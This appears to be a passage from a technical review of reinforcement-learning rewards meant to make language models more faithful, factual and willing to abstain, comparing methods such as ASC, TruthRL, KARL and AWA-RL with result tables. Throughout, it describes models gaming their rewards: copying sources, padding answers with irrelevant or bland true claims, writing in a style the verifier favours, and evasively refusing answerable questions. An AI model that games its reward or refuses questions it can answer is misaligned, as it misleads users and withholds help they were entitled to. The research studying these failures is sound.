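| Sentence | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under ASC |
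|---|---|---|
| Each sentence of the full answer | +0.58 | +0.53 |
| The same sentences in the answer with the extra claim | −1.73 | +0.53 |
| The 37% sentence | −1.73 | −1.87 |
| The one-sentence answer | +0.58 | +0.53 |
| The copied passage | +0.58 | −1.87 |

A sentence that fails a test can never have a positive advantage, because its credit is 0, the minimum, and the mean can't be lower than that. If any sentence in the pool has credit above 0, the mean is also above 0 and the failing sentence's advantage is negative. Otherwise, every advantage is 0.

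The one-sentence answer and the full answer still receive the same advantage per sentence, but training favors the full answer because reinforcing its second sentence makes the model more likely to continue after the first. This happens only when an added sentence has above-average credit. The marker that ends an answer has an advantage of 0, so training favors stopping over adding a supported sentence whose credit is below the pool's mean. ASC therefore keeps some of precision's bias against doubtful but worthwhile claims.

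### Results on four models

The researchers trained four models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested each model on those two datasets and three it had not been trained on, which makes 20 combinations of model and test set. A separate judge model, Gemma-4-31B, flagged unsupported authored sentences. The sentence reward is a simpler version of ASC that gives credit for any supported sentence, copied or not. These are the averages for Qwen3.5-9B over the five test sets.

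| Training | Unsupported authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words | Words per answer | Answers that decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 97 | 5% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27% | 83 | 23% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6% | 29 | 80% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 31% | 92 | 12% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 109 | 0.2% |

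The copy penalty has by far the lowest error rate, but an error rate means little without a measure of how much the model still writes. Across all 20 combinations, ASC cut the rate of unsupported authored sentences by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported ones by 46%. A method counted as taking a shortcut if copying, vacuous sentences or refusals rose by more than 3 points, or if answers became more than 15% shorter. ASC never took a shortcut, while the three other methods did in 55 of their 60 results.

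Each part of ASC seems to be needed. When Pham and colleagues removed the copy test from Qwen3.5-9B's training, the model's copy share rose to 33%, higher than before training. Removing the vacuity test raised the error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, from 3.7% to 7.5%. Another variant summed the credits in each answer and gave the whole answer one advantage. That model wrote more supported sentences (3.3 per answer) but made more errors on four of the five test sets, as expected when any sentence with some credit raises the total.

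A model could cheat by copying just under half of each sentence. The trained models did this less than the untrained ones, with 9.2% of authored sentences just below the limit, against 11.3%. The test only matches strings, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. But by a looser measure of similarity, near-copies were also rarer after training in 17 of the 20 combinations.

Human annotators confirmed the drop in unsupported sentences, but their figures showed a smaller drop than the judge model's. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, two annotators labeled one authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before ASC and one from after, without knowing which version had written which. They found 33.2% unsupported before ASC and 24.8% after, a relative fall of a quarter. The judge model's figures for the same model and test set were 27.9% and 17.4%, a relative fall of more than a third.

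It is less clear whether the answers became more useful. Two judge models that compared whole answers rated ASC's about equal to the untrained model's, with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. They did not prefer any of the other methods to the untrained model, and they rated the copy penalty far below it. The human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs, preferred the untrained model's in 12, and rated the rest as ties. If the annotators had no real preference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in eight.

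The responses' coverage of the reference answers' key points rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%, so the 46% increase in supported authored sentences greatly overstates what readers gained. Some of those sentences replaced copied ones, and some are off topic. For example, when Qwen3.5-4B answered the original lottery question after ASC training, it explained state tax and federal withholding correctly, then added a sentence on how jackpots are paid out. None of the three tests measures whether a sentence helps answer the question.

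### Refusing less when refusing is right

ASC eliminates nearly all refusals, including some sound ones. "The sources do not say" usually earns no credit, because the checker either rejects it or accepts it from the question alone. In the example where the question was about California but the two passages were about Texas, a sentence about Texas lottery tax in the model's own words would earn full credit. Training would then push the model away from the honest response and towards a supported but irrelevant one.

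Before ASC training, the models declined to answer some questions, and the judge found that the passages lacked the answer in 85% of those cases. After training, the models answered most of these questions. Only 5.5% of the authored sentences in those answers were unsupported, but the judge still tended to prefer the original refusals, giving ASC a win rate of 32%.

The passages in these tests often lack the answer. By the judge's labels, they contained it for only 248 of the 1,000 ELI5 questions, yet Qwen3.5-9B declined just 0.3% of the 1,000 after ASC training. With the KL penalty it declined 46%, which Pham and colleagues count as a shortcut. Many of those refusals may have been appropriate, since 79% of refusals under that method, across all models and test sets, were on questions the passages didn't answer. With the copy penalty, 47% of refusals were on questions the passages answered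 fully or in part, which looks much more like evasion. A higher refusal rate could therefore reflect either appropriate refusals or evasion.

Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a reward for correct refusals. Partial answers need a similar reward for saying what the sources leave out. A sentence such as "The passages give the federal rates but not the state's" can be the most useful one in an answer, but a reward that credits only supported facts may give the model little reason to write it.

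It is also unknown whether larger models behave the same way, since the largest one tested had 9 billion parameters. Each competing method had only one training run per model, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance. The evidence for the shortcuts is stronger, because they appeared in both model families and under several kinds of training.

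## Can a factuality reward cut errors without cutting content?

With a factuality reward, the model answers from memory and a checker looks up evidence afterwards. The model can game this reward in much the same ways as a faithfulness reward. Ideally, training would remove the false claims and leave the true ones. Two teams report results close to this with very different rewards. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues count supported claims and add credit for relevance. Chen, Asai and colleagues give the whole answer either 1 or 0, and argue that scores based on counting claims make answers worse.

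### Counting claims and judging relevance

The reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues propose has three terms:

R = F/(T + 1) + d·log(1 + F) + r·W

F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims, so the first term is the smoothed precision described earlier. The second is a bonus for detail that grows more slowly as claims accumulate. In the third, W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights d and r set the size of the two bonuses. If both are 0.1, winning the judge's comparison adds as much to the reward as the detail bonus does when supported claims rise from 10 to 29.

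The team first trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each of 3,000 questions, then trained it on about 4,000 more questions with a version of GRPO. The table shows averages over six tests of long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's, so 50% means no change in quality.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
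|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (d = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (d = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (d = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When the reward measured only precision, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, but the answers scored lower with the judge because some of the facts had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

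The paper does not explain why a reward for precision produced more claims. One possibility is the 1 in the denominator, which lowers the scores of short answers more than those of long ones. But the model was already making about 31 claims per answer after the first stage, and going from 31 to 40 at 75% precision adds only 0.005 to the score. Precision itself may create a stronger incentive, since adding a claim that is more likely to be supported than the answer's average claim raises expected precision. For example, adding ten certain facts about immigration law to an answer with 17.5 supported claims out of 31 would raise its score from about 0.54 to 0.65. Both explanations are inferences from the formula, and the experiment doesn't test either.

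The detail bonus made the problem worse, lowering the win rate to 36.9%. This effect is surprisingly large for a bonus worth less than 0.04 in total. Some of it may be chance, since there is only one result per setting. The relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%, while the model still made more supported claims than before training and half as many unsupported ones. The team therefore chose precision plus relevance for its main model.

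In one of the paper's examples, training removed errors and added content at the same time. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model invented a founder and a figure for yearly emergency visits. The trained model left both out but gave the hospital's address, which the untrained model had omitted. Presumably the untrained model could also have given the address, but nothing in particular prompted it to.

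The win rate calls for some caution, though, because it ranged from 65.2% on one test to 47.1% on another with especially hard questions, and no human checked the answers. The judge used in training also assesses general quality, so "relevance" is a loose name for what it rewards. Still, the judge seems to add something that controlling length can't. When the team used DPO with pairs of answers of similar length, preferring the more precise answer in each pair, precision reached 67.8% but the win rate was only 37.8%.

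### One point or none

Chen, Asai and colleagues score each answer as a whole during training instead of counting its claims. For each answer, a retriever selects eight excerpts from web pages collected in advance, and a verifier model checks the answer against them. The answer earns one point unless the verifier finds a contradiction, and the verifier is instructed not to treat omissions as errors.

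The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B on questions that real users had asked chatbots. On biographies, its error rate, the share of claims that were wrong, fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. Averaged over biographies and a second test of rarer people, places and other subjects, it fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, which is the paper's headline reduction of 39%.

The biographies also shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly everything the model dropped was wrong. This is perhaps the best evidence that a factuality reward can cut errors without cutting content.

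This result is surprising for an all-or-nothing reward, because the safest answer under such a reward is silence. Chen, Asai and colleagues explain it by the KL penalty, which preserves the starting odds between responses with equal rewards. All error-free responses, including silence, score 1, so a correct biography does not become less likely relative to silence.

However, answers can get shorter even if training keeps those odds the same. Suppose a model writes a long biography 80% of the time and a short one 20% of the time, and that 10% of the long ones and 50% of the short ones contain no errors. Long error-free biographies then make up 8% of all its answers and short ones 10%. If training removes the biographies with errors, short ones go from 20% of the model's output to 56%. The theory therefore allows answers to get much shorter, and it doesn't guarantee that the model will keep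 its true claims. That presumably depends on how well the model can tell which of its claims are doubtful.

### Full marks for "I don't know"

"I don't know" contradicts no document, so it gets a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. By Chow's rule, the confidence threshold for answering is therefore 1, so the reward gives the model no reason to answer any question it could get wrong. Some other part of the training has to keep it answering those questions.

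Suppose that, for one question, the untrained model answers correctly with probability 0.30, abstains with probability 0.10 and answers wrongly with probability 0.60. Correct answers and abstentions both score 1, so the KL penalty preserves their 3 to 1 odds. With the penalty strength used for Qwen3-8B (β = 0.001), the best policy gives wrong answers almost no probability. It therefore answers correctly with probability of about 0.75 (0.30/0.40) and abstains with probability of about 0.25 (0.10/0.40).

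The results on two sets of short questions look quite different from this pattern, which would make the model far more accurate if it held for new questions. PopQA has questions about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The instructions allowed the model to say it didn't know. The shares of correct answers below are calculated from the error rates and accuracies in the paper.

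| Response | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Abstains | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |

Abstentions replaced the wrong answers, and correct answers became slightly rarer. The calculation's 0.75 assumes that training can adjust the probabilities for each question separately. It can for questions in the training set, because the verifier has documents and its verdicts indicate which answers are right. For a new question, the model has no verdicts to learn from, only what it already knew. Training on other questions can't teach it who directed an obscure film, but it can teach it to abstain when unsure.

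A second test supports this reading. When the instructions required an answer to every question, the trained model got 20.6% right on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA, almost exactly what the untrained model had scored. So training neither added nor destroyed much knowledge. If the model's other answers stayed the same, comparing these scores with the table implies that the answers it replaced with "I don't know" would have been right about 5% of the time on PopQA and 17% on GPQA. Abstaining on those questions was worthwhile for anyone who loses at least a fifth as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one.

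This good outcome depended on safeguards outside the reward. In a test of different penalty strengths, β = 0.001 led to short, uninformative answers with few errors but low quality, while β = 0.003 prevented this. The main run on Qwen3-8B used 0.001 and the run on the smaller Qwen3-4B used 0.003, so the safe value seems to vary. The team also planned to stop training if any of ten tests of general ability fell by more than 10%. The paper uses the same ten tests to show that the model kept its skills. Stopping early is sensible, but it means that the preserved skills are partly a result of when the team stopped.

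### Do the two papers disagree?

Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with a continuous reward from VeriScore, the claim-checking method that the other team uses. This reduced errors on long answers to an average of 40.6%, almost as low as the 37.5% with the binary reward. But the model's score on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under the binary reward. The team found that the continuous reward encouraged true but irrelevant statements and bland ones that could hardly be wrong.

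This result does not necessarily contradict the 54.4% win rate, because the paper describes no relevance term in its continuous reward. The closest match in the other team's table is therefore the row for precision alone, where the win rate also fell. Both papers find that rewarding only the share of supported claims makes answers less useful. They propose different remedies, and neither team tested the other's.

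The AlpacaEval comparison has another weakness. The drop from 54.7 to 42.2 is about 23%, but training was supposed to stop at a 10% drop. An earlier version of that model might have lost less quality, though it would probably also have made more errors.

The binary reward differs from VeriScore in several ways at once, so Chen, Asai and colleagues tried three rewards in between. The first gave 1 if at least half the claims were supported and 0 otherwise, and answers still got worse. The second used the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict, and the model again produced true but less relevant statements. For the third, the verifier rated the whole answer from 0 to 10, and the model learned to write in a style that the verifier scored highly. The reward that worked gave a single strict verdict on the whole answer; a binary score alone was evidently not enough, nor was a milder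 test for each claim.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer comparison because its version of the continuous reward includes the detail and relevance terms. Its F1 score combines precision with the number of supported claims, and is averaged here over five tests.

| Model | Untrained | Continuous reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
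| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, and the choice of model matters much more. Both rewards helped Llama considerably but barely helped the smaller Qwen models. But this F1 score gives irrelevant facts as much credit as relevant ones, so we can't tell from similar scores which reward produces more useful answers.

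Luo and colleagues raised scores on all four models without using a reward. They checked the steps in a model's written reasoning, labeled each one reliable or unreliable, and had GPT-5 rewrite the final answer using only the reliable steps. They then trained the model to produce both the labels and the trimmed answer. Scores rose by 2.6 to 10.3 points over the untrained models. The full method, which adds a second training stage for smaller models, made the Qwen models' answers 56% to 63% shorter. Much of the original text evidently contributed little that the score counts.

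On short questions, *FAITH* (2026) compared a binary right-or-wrong reward with a finer one that also reflects the model's uncertainty. The finer reward raised precision by 1.5 points and the binary one by 0.7. A difference that small is weak evidence about long answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retrained the *FAITH* model without its retrieval step and got about a quarter of the published gain.

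They also tried to reproduce the results of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Precision rose by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, while the number of supported claims fell. The new run had about a tenth of the training steps and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so it doesn't refute the original result. But it shows how weak the relevance term can be. The judge preferred the trained model's answer in about a third of cases, so with r = 0.1 the term added only about 0.03 to the average reward. Answers with more irrelevant facts still tended to earn higher rewards.

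Amatya and colleagues found a side effect on short questions too. On SimpleQA, training cut the Llama model's abstention rate from 81% to 41% and raised its rate of wrong answers from 15% to 53%. The first stage alone, in which the model imitates precise long answers, had almost the same effect. Training with the reward then did not reverse it, which makes sense because an answer with no supported claims scores 0 whether the model abstains or invents a claim.

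### Listing what an answer should contain

Counting true claims is a crude measure of content, because a biography can keep all nine of its correct claims and still omit what made the person famous. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore had two AI models each list the key points for every question, using the source document where there was one, and had a third model merge the lists. During training, a judge checked which points an answer covered, with most of the credit going to points marked as required.

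They compared several rewards on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The strictest reward is 1 if the judge finds every factual sentence supported and 0 otherwise. The table shows results, averaged over two judges, on FACTS Grounding, a test in which models answer from a supplied document. "Clean" is the percentage of answers with no unsupported sentence, and "covered" is the score for key points.

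| Reward | Qwen, clean | Qwen, covered | DeepSeek, clean | DeepSeek, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44 | 60 | 37 | 62 |
| Support only | 81 | 43 | 76 | 42 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 71 | 55 | 65 | 32 |
| Support and key points | 61 | 72 | 78 | 73 |
| Support, key points and relevance | 58 | 75 | 77 | 70 |
| Key points only | 25 | 85 | 29 | 86 |

(The paper's main figures also average in tests without documents. On one of those, the untrained Qwen model covered 39% of the key points and every trained version less than 5%, even the one rewarded only for coverage, so the averages are hard to interpret.)

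Under the support-only reward, the number of claims per answer fell by about half for Qwen and by more than half for DeepSeek. In early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank so quickly that the team had to add a penalty for very short ones. The binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues had largely avoided this loss of content. The two experiments used different models, questions and settings, but the most likely reason for the different results is that they tested claims differently. A claim that the documents don't mention passes a test for contradictions but fails a test for support. A faithfulness reward has to fail such claims, so the encouraging figures for biographies may not apply to it.

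The detail and relevance terms recovered most of the lost coverage for Qwen and none for DeepSeek. Adding key points worked much better. On DeepSeek, it gave far higher coverage than the support-only reward and slightly more clean answers. On Qwen, it raised coverage from 43 to 72 but reduced clean answers from 81 to 61.

Rewarding coverage of key points discourages abstention. The reward for support and key points is 0.5G + 0.5C, where G is 1 if the answer makes no unsupported claim and 0 otherwise, and C is the coverage score. An abstention long enough to escape the short-answer penalty makes no unsupported claim and covers no key points, so it receives 0.5. An answer with coverage C and probability p of making no unsupported claim receives 0.5p + 0.5C on average, which is more than 0.5 when p is greater than 1 − C. For example, a model that can cover 80% of the key points gets a higher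 average reward by answering if it has more than a 20% chance of making no unsupported claim.

That threshold is low, and it falls to zero when an answer covers everything. The first unsupported sentence lowers the reward by half a point and later ones don't lower it further, so a model that is likely to make one mistake has no incentive to avoid a second. Replacing G with the share of supported sentences would penalize each mistake, but would also bring back precision's incentive to pad an answer with safe sentences. Wang and colleagues did not test that version.

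## What happens when abstention has its own reward?

In most of the rewards described so far, the value of an abstention is a by-product of the formula. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one of the same name behind SAFE, set it deliberately in *TruthRL*. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, this ternary reward puts the answer threshold at 0.5. Most later work on the subject uses it as a baseline.

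### Why a binary reward can't tell abstaining from error

The usual alternative is a binary reward, which Wei and colleagues define as 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group, and here an abstention always gets the same reward as a wrong answer. The table shows the advantages in three possible groups of eight responses.

| Correct, abstaining, wrong | Binary: abstaining | Binary: wrong | Ternary: abstaining | Ternary: wrong |
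|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 6 | 0 | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 2, 5 | −0.38 | −0.38 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 4, 2, 2 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

The binary reward never makes abstaining more likely, and it makes abstaining less likely whenever a group contains a correct answer. In TruthRL's runs with the binary reward, abstention quickly fell to almost zero.

Under the ternary reward, abstaining always scores higher than a wrong answer, but training reinforces it only when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Wei and colleagues say that any group with an abstention and at least one correct answer discourages abstention. The middle row shows that this is too broad, since abstaining still has a positive advantage when there are one correct answer and five wrong ones. The advantage changes sign when half the attempts are correct, as the threshold of 0.5 implies.

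### TruthRL with and without retrieval

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, giving them up to 50 web pages per question in the retrieval setting. A 70-billion-parameter judge model compared each answer with a reference. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, in percent.

| Training | Retrieval: correct | Retrieval: wrong | Retrieval: abstains | No retrieval: correct | No retrieval: wrong | No retrieval: abstains |
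|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.7 |
| Binary reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0 |
| Ternary reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |

With retrieval, the ternary reward more than halved wrong answers and raised accuracy from 48.8% to 56.6%. Averaged over CRAG and three other question sets, wrong answers fell by at least 61% for both Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, with and without retrieval, but accuracy rose only for Llama with retrieval. Accuracy fell by about one point for Llama without retrieval and Qwen with retrieval, and by four points for Qwen without retrieval.

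The ternary reward gave lower accuracy than the binary one. On CRAG with retrieval, the ternary model's abstention rate was 23.8 percentage points higher than the binary model's, and its accuracy was 3.7 points lower. If the two models otherwise answered alike, only about 16% of the withheld answers would have been right.

On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the ternary model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest, while some of the other models were wrong on nearly all of them. Training with the ternary reward also teaches a model to answer better. On comparison questions such as "Which is larger, A or B?", accuracy rose from 49.5% to 68.9% while the abstention rate rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so abstention explains little of the improvement.

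The reward did not make the models cautious enough on every dataset. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, Llama with retrieval abstained on 69% of questions and still got slightly more of the rest wrong than right, so it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### R-Tuning and the cost of teaching by example

R-Tuning, an older method, trains the model to imitate a set of answers and abstentions instead of using a reward. In the version that Wei and colleagues tested, the untrained model first answers each training question 256 times. If none of the answers is right, "I don't know" becomes the correct response for that question.

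The model may learn to abstain without learning when it should. After R-Tuning on CRAG, a model abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. When trained with the ternary reward instead, it abstained on 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same fault on another test. Their R-Tuned Llama abstained on 87.8% of ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, although the untrained model had answered 81.7% of them correctly. They also reran the ternary reward and got nearly the same GSM8K figures as Wei and colleagues. But on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, their ternary model abstained on 28% of questions and its accuracy fell by 11 points. Abstention learned from a reward transfers to new tasks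 better than abstention learned by imitation, but the model can still abstain on questions it should answer.

### Is zero the right value?

Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, and concluded that 0 was best. However, their "truthfulness" score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an abstention counts as 0. This puts models trained with a different abstention reward at a disadvantage. The last three columns below show the runs rescored with abstention worth −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The best score in each column is in bold.

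| Abstention reward in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstains | Scored at −0.5 | Scored at 0 | Scored at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 23.1 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | **25.2** | **37.2** | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 17.9 | 34.7 | **51.6** |

If an abstention is worth half a correct answer, the run trained with 0.5 is the best of the three. The paper rescores its main model with all three values, and each time that model beats the untrained model, R-Tuning and two other kinds of fine-tuning. The paper doesn't rescore the other two runs.

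The neutral run is still a good default. It leads for any abstention value between about −0.74 and 0.26, which includes −0.5, so it beats the run trained for −0.5 at that run's own price. The reason is visible in what changed between the runs. Moving from −0.5 to 0 replaced 8.6 points of answers with abstentions, and only 13% of those answers would have been right. With abstention at −0.5 the threshold is 0.25, so the model should have withheld them already. Moving from 0 to 0.5 replaced another 9.7 points, of which 63% would have been right. That lies between the two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.75, so a user who values abstention at 0.5 should want those answers withheld and a user who values it at 0 should not. (These are net differences between single training runs, so they are rough.)

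### The same reward on smaller models

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues varied the abstention reward more widely in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (January 2026). They trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1.

| Abstention reward | Answer threshold | Granite: correct | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstains | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstains |
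|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

Qwen's abstention rate rises gradually, while Granite's jumps from 7% to 78% and then to 100%. The difference probably comes from how each model's average accuracy compares with the threshold. Before training, Granite was right on 48% of the questions it chose to answer, and its abstention rate jumps as the threshold passes that figure. Qwen was right on 71%, which is above every threshold in the table.

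Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive a similar rule. To a first approximation, a model keeps answering if its average success rate is above the threshold. In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned a reward for abstaining on GSM8K problems, and no run that started above the threshold ended with it abstaining on 80% or more. Chow's rule applies the threshold to each question separately. If training sometimes applies it to the average instead, a model can stop giving high-confidence answers as well as guesses.

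Jha and colleagues' results on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, mostly fit this account. After an R-Tuning stage, Granite was right on about 27% of the problems it answered, and its abstention rate rose above 50% as the threshold increased from 0.25 to 0.375. But after the same kind of stage on MedMCQA, its abstention rate stayed between 4% and 8% for every abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.1. Average accuracy does not explain this result.

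Without such a stage, Granite never learned to abstain on MATH. Only 0.03% of the untrained model's answers included "I don't know", so GRPO almost never had an abstention to reinforce.

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards for abstention reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. This understates the loss for Qwen, whose accuracy fell from 65.4% to 48.0% with a reward of 0.3. If abstentions are worth 0, the untrained model with the "I don't know" option scores 38.1 and the best trained version 37.7, so the training improves the score only if abstentions have a positive value. The test also had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

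In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained TruthRL with different abstention rewards, and its coverage barely changed. The same setting had almost no effect in one study, had a moderate effect in another and led the model to abstain on every question in a third. A developer therefore can't choose a reward value from theory and expect the abstention rate that the theory predicts.

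### Rewards that adapt to the question

Three methods from 2026 make the abstention reward depend on how hard each question is for the model. A fixed reward already produces different decisions on easy and hard questions, because the model's chance of being right differs. This weakens the usual argument for adaptive rewards, which is that a fixed reward ignores difficulty. Adaptive rewards should instead be judged by whether they change the probability of being right at which answering becomes worthwhile.

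TIAR, by Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), estimates that probability from the group of attempts that GRPO already samples. They argue that an abstention should earn 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempts that were correct. Abstaining then earns 1 on a question the model always gets wrong and −1 on one it always gets right. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so the two rewards are equal when p is 0.5. This is the same threshold as the ternary reward's, although they present TIAR as an improvement on it. TIAR does double the gap between answering and abstaining on every question, which strengthens the training signal but doesn't change which of the two it favors.

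TIAR computes the ordinary ternary advantages first and then adds 1 − 2p to those of the abstentions. Putting 1 − 2p into the reward instead would also change the group's mean. In a group with one correct answer, two abstentions and five wrong answers, that would lower the correct answer's advantage from 2.12 to 1.54, weakening the most valuable signal in the group. TIAR's method leaves that advantage unchanged and raises the abstentions' advantage from 0.71 to 1.37. The added term always has the same sign as the abstentions' original advantage, so it never changes whether abstention is encouraged or discouraged.

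*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents AWA-RL, a method for training agents that search Wikipedia in several steps. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention 1 − p^γ, where p is the model's success rate on the question before this training and γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, abstaining earns 1 − p and answering earns p on average, so the break-even point is again 0.5. Lower values of γ reduce the break-even point, which is about 0.25 at the team's preferred setting of γ = 0.2.

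A correct answer still earns a reward of 1, so the expected reward for answering is p, not p^γ as the paper states. The paper's formula would put the break-even point at 0.03 when γ is 0.2.

AWA-RL measures p before training, so the threshold doesn't follow the model as it improves. With γ = 1, if the model got a question right 30% of the time before training, the reward for abstaining is 0.7, and the model still does better to abstain once it gets the question right 60% of the time. AWA-RL also lowers the abstention reward when a batch contains more abstentions than the success rates predict, and raises it when there are fewer. This adjustment moves the threshold for every question in the batch.

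KARL, Gao and colleagues' method, differs most from the ternary reward. An abstention earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one of the eight responses in a group is correct, and 1 if none is. Suppose the other seven responses all attempt the question. The chance that none of them is right is (1 − p)⁷, so abstaining and answering have the same expected reward when p = (1 − p)⁷, or about 0.20.

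This threshold depends on how often the model currently abstains. It rises to 0.32 if only three of the other seven responses attempt the question, and to 0.5 if only one does. If none does, an abstention is certain to earn 1. The more a model abstains, the more KARL's reward favors abstaining. *REIN* (2026), which uses the same any-correct-answer test, acknowledges that the estimated boundary of a model's knowledge depends on the group size and the current policy.

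| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstention | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| TIAR, as derived | 1 | −1 | 1 − 2p | 0.5 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − p | 0.5 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 − p^0.2 | 0.25 |
| KARL, if all others answer | 1 | −1 | 1 or −1 | 0.20 |

The AWA-RL rows leave out the batch adjustment and assume the model's success rate hasn't changed. They also leave out a separate reward for citing the right documents, which has a larger weight than the answer itself. An agent that gives up early and cites little would lose points on citations, so none of these figures is exactly what an agent loses by abstaining in AWA-RL.

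### Do the adaptive rewards help?

TIAR's gains are small, as expected of a method that doesn't change the threshold. On AbstentionBench, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, it beat the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good more than a third of the time. Accuracy was higher on 11 of 24 datasets. Each result comes from a single run of 20 training steps. Scaling the added term by 0.3 made both abstention and accuracy worse, while scaling it by 0.5 or 1 did not, which looks more like noise between runs than a real effect of the setting.

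The evidence for AWA-RL is better because Zhang, Fan and colleagues compared it with fixed rewards on the same scale. The table shows averages over three sets of multi-step questions for Qwen2.5-7B, which was first trained to imitate a stronger model's successful searches.

| Abstention reward | Break-even p | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0 | 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
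| Fixed, 0.2 | 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 0.25 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| Fixed, 0.4 | 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 0.38 | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 0.5 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

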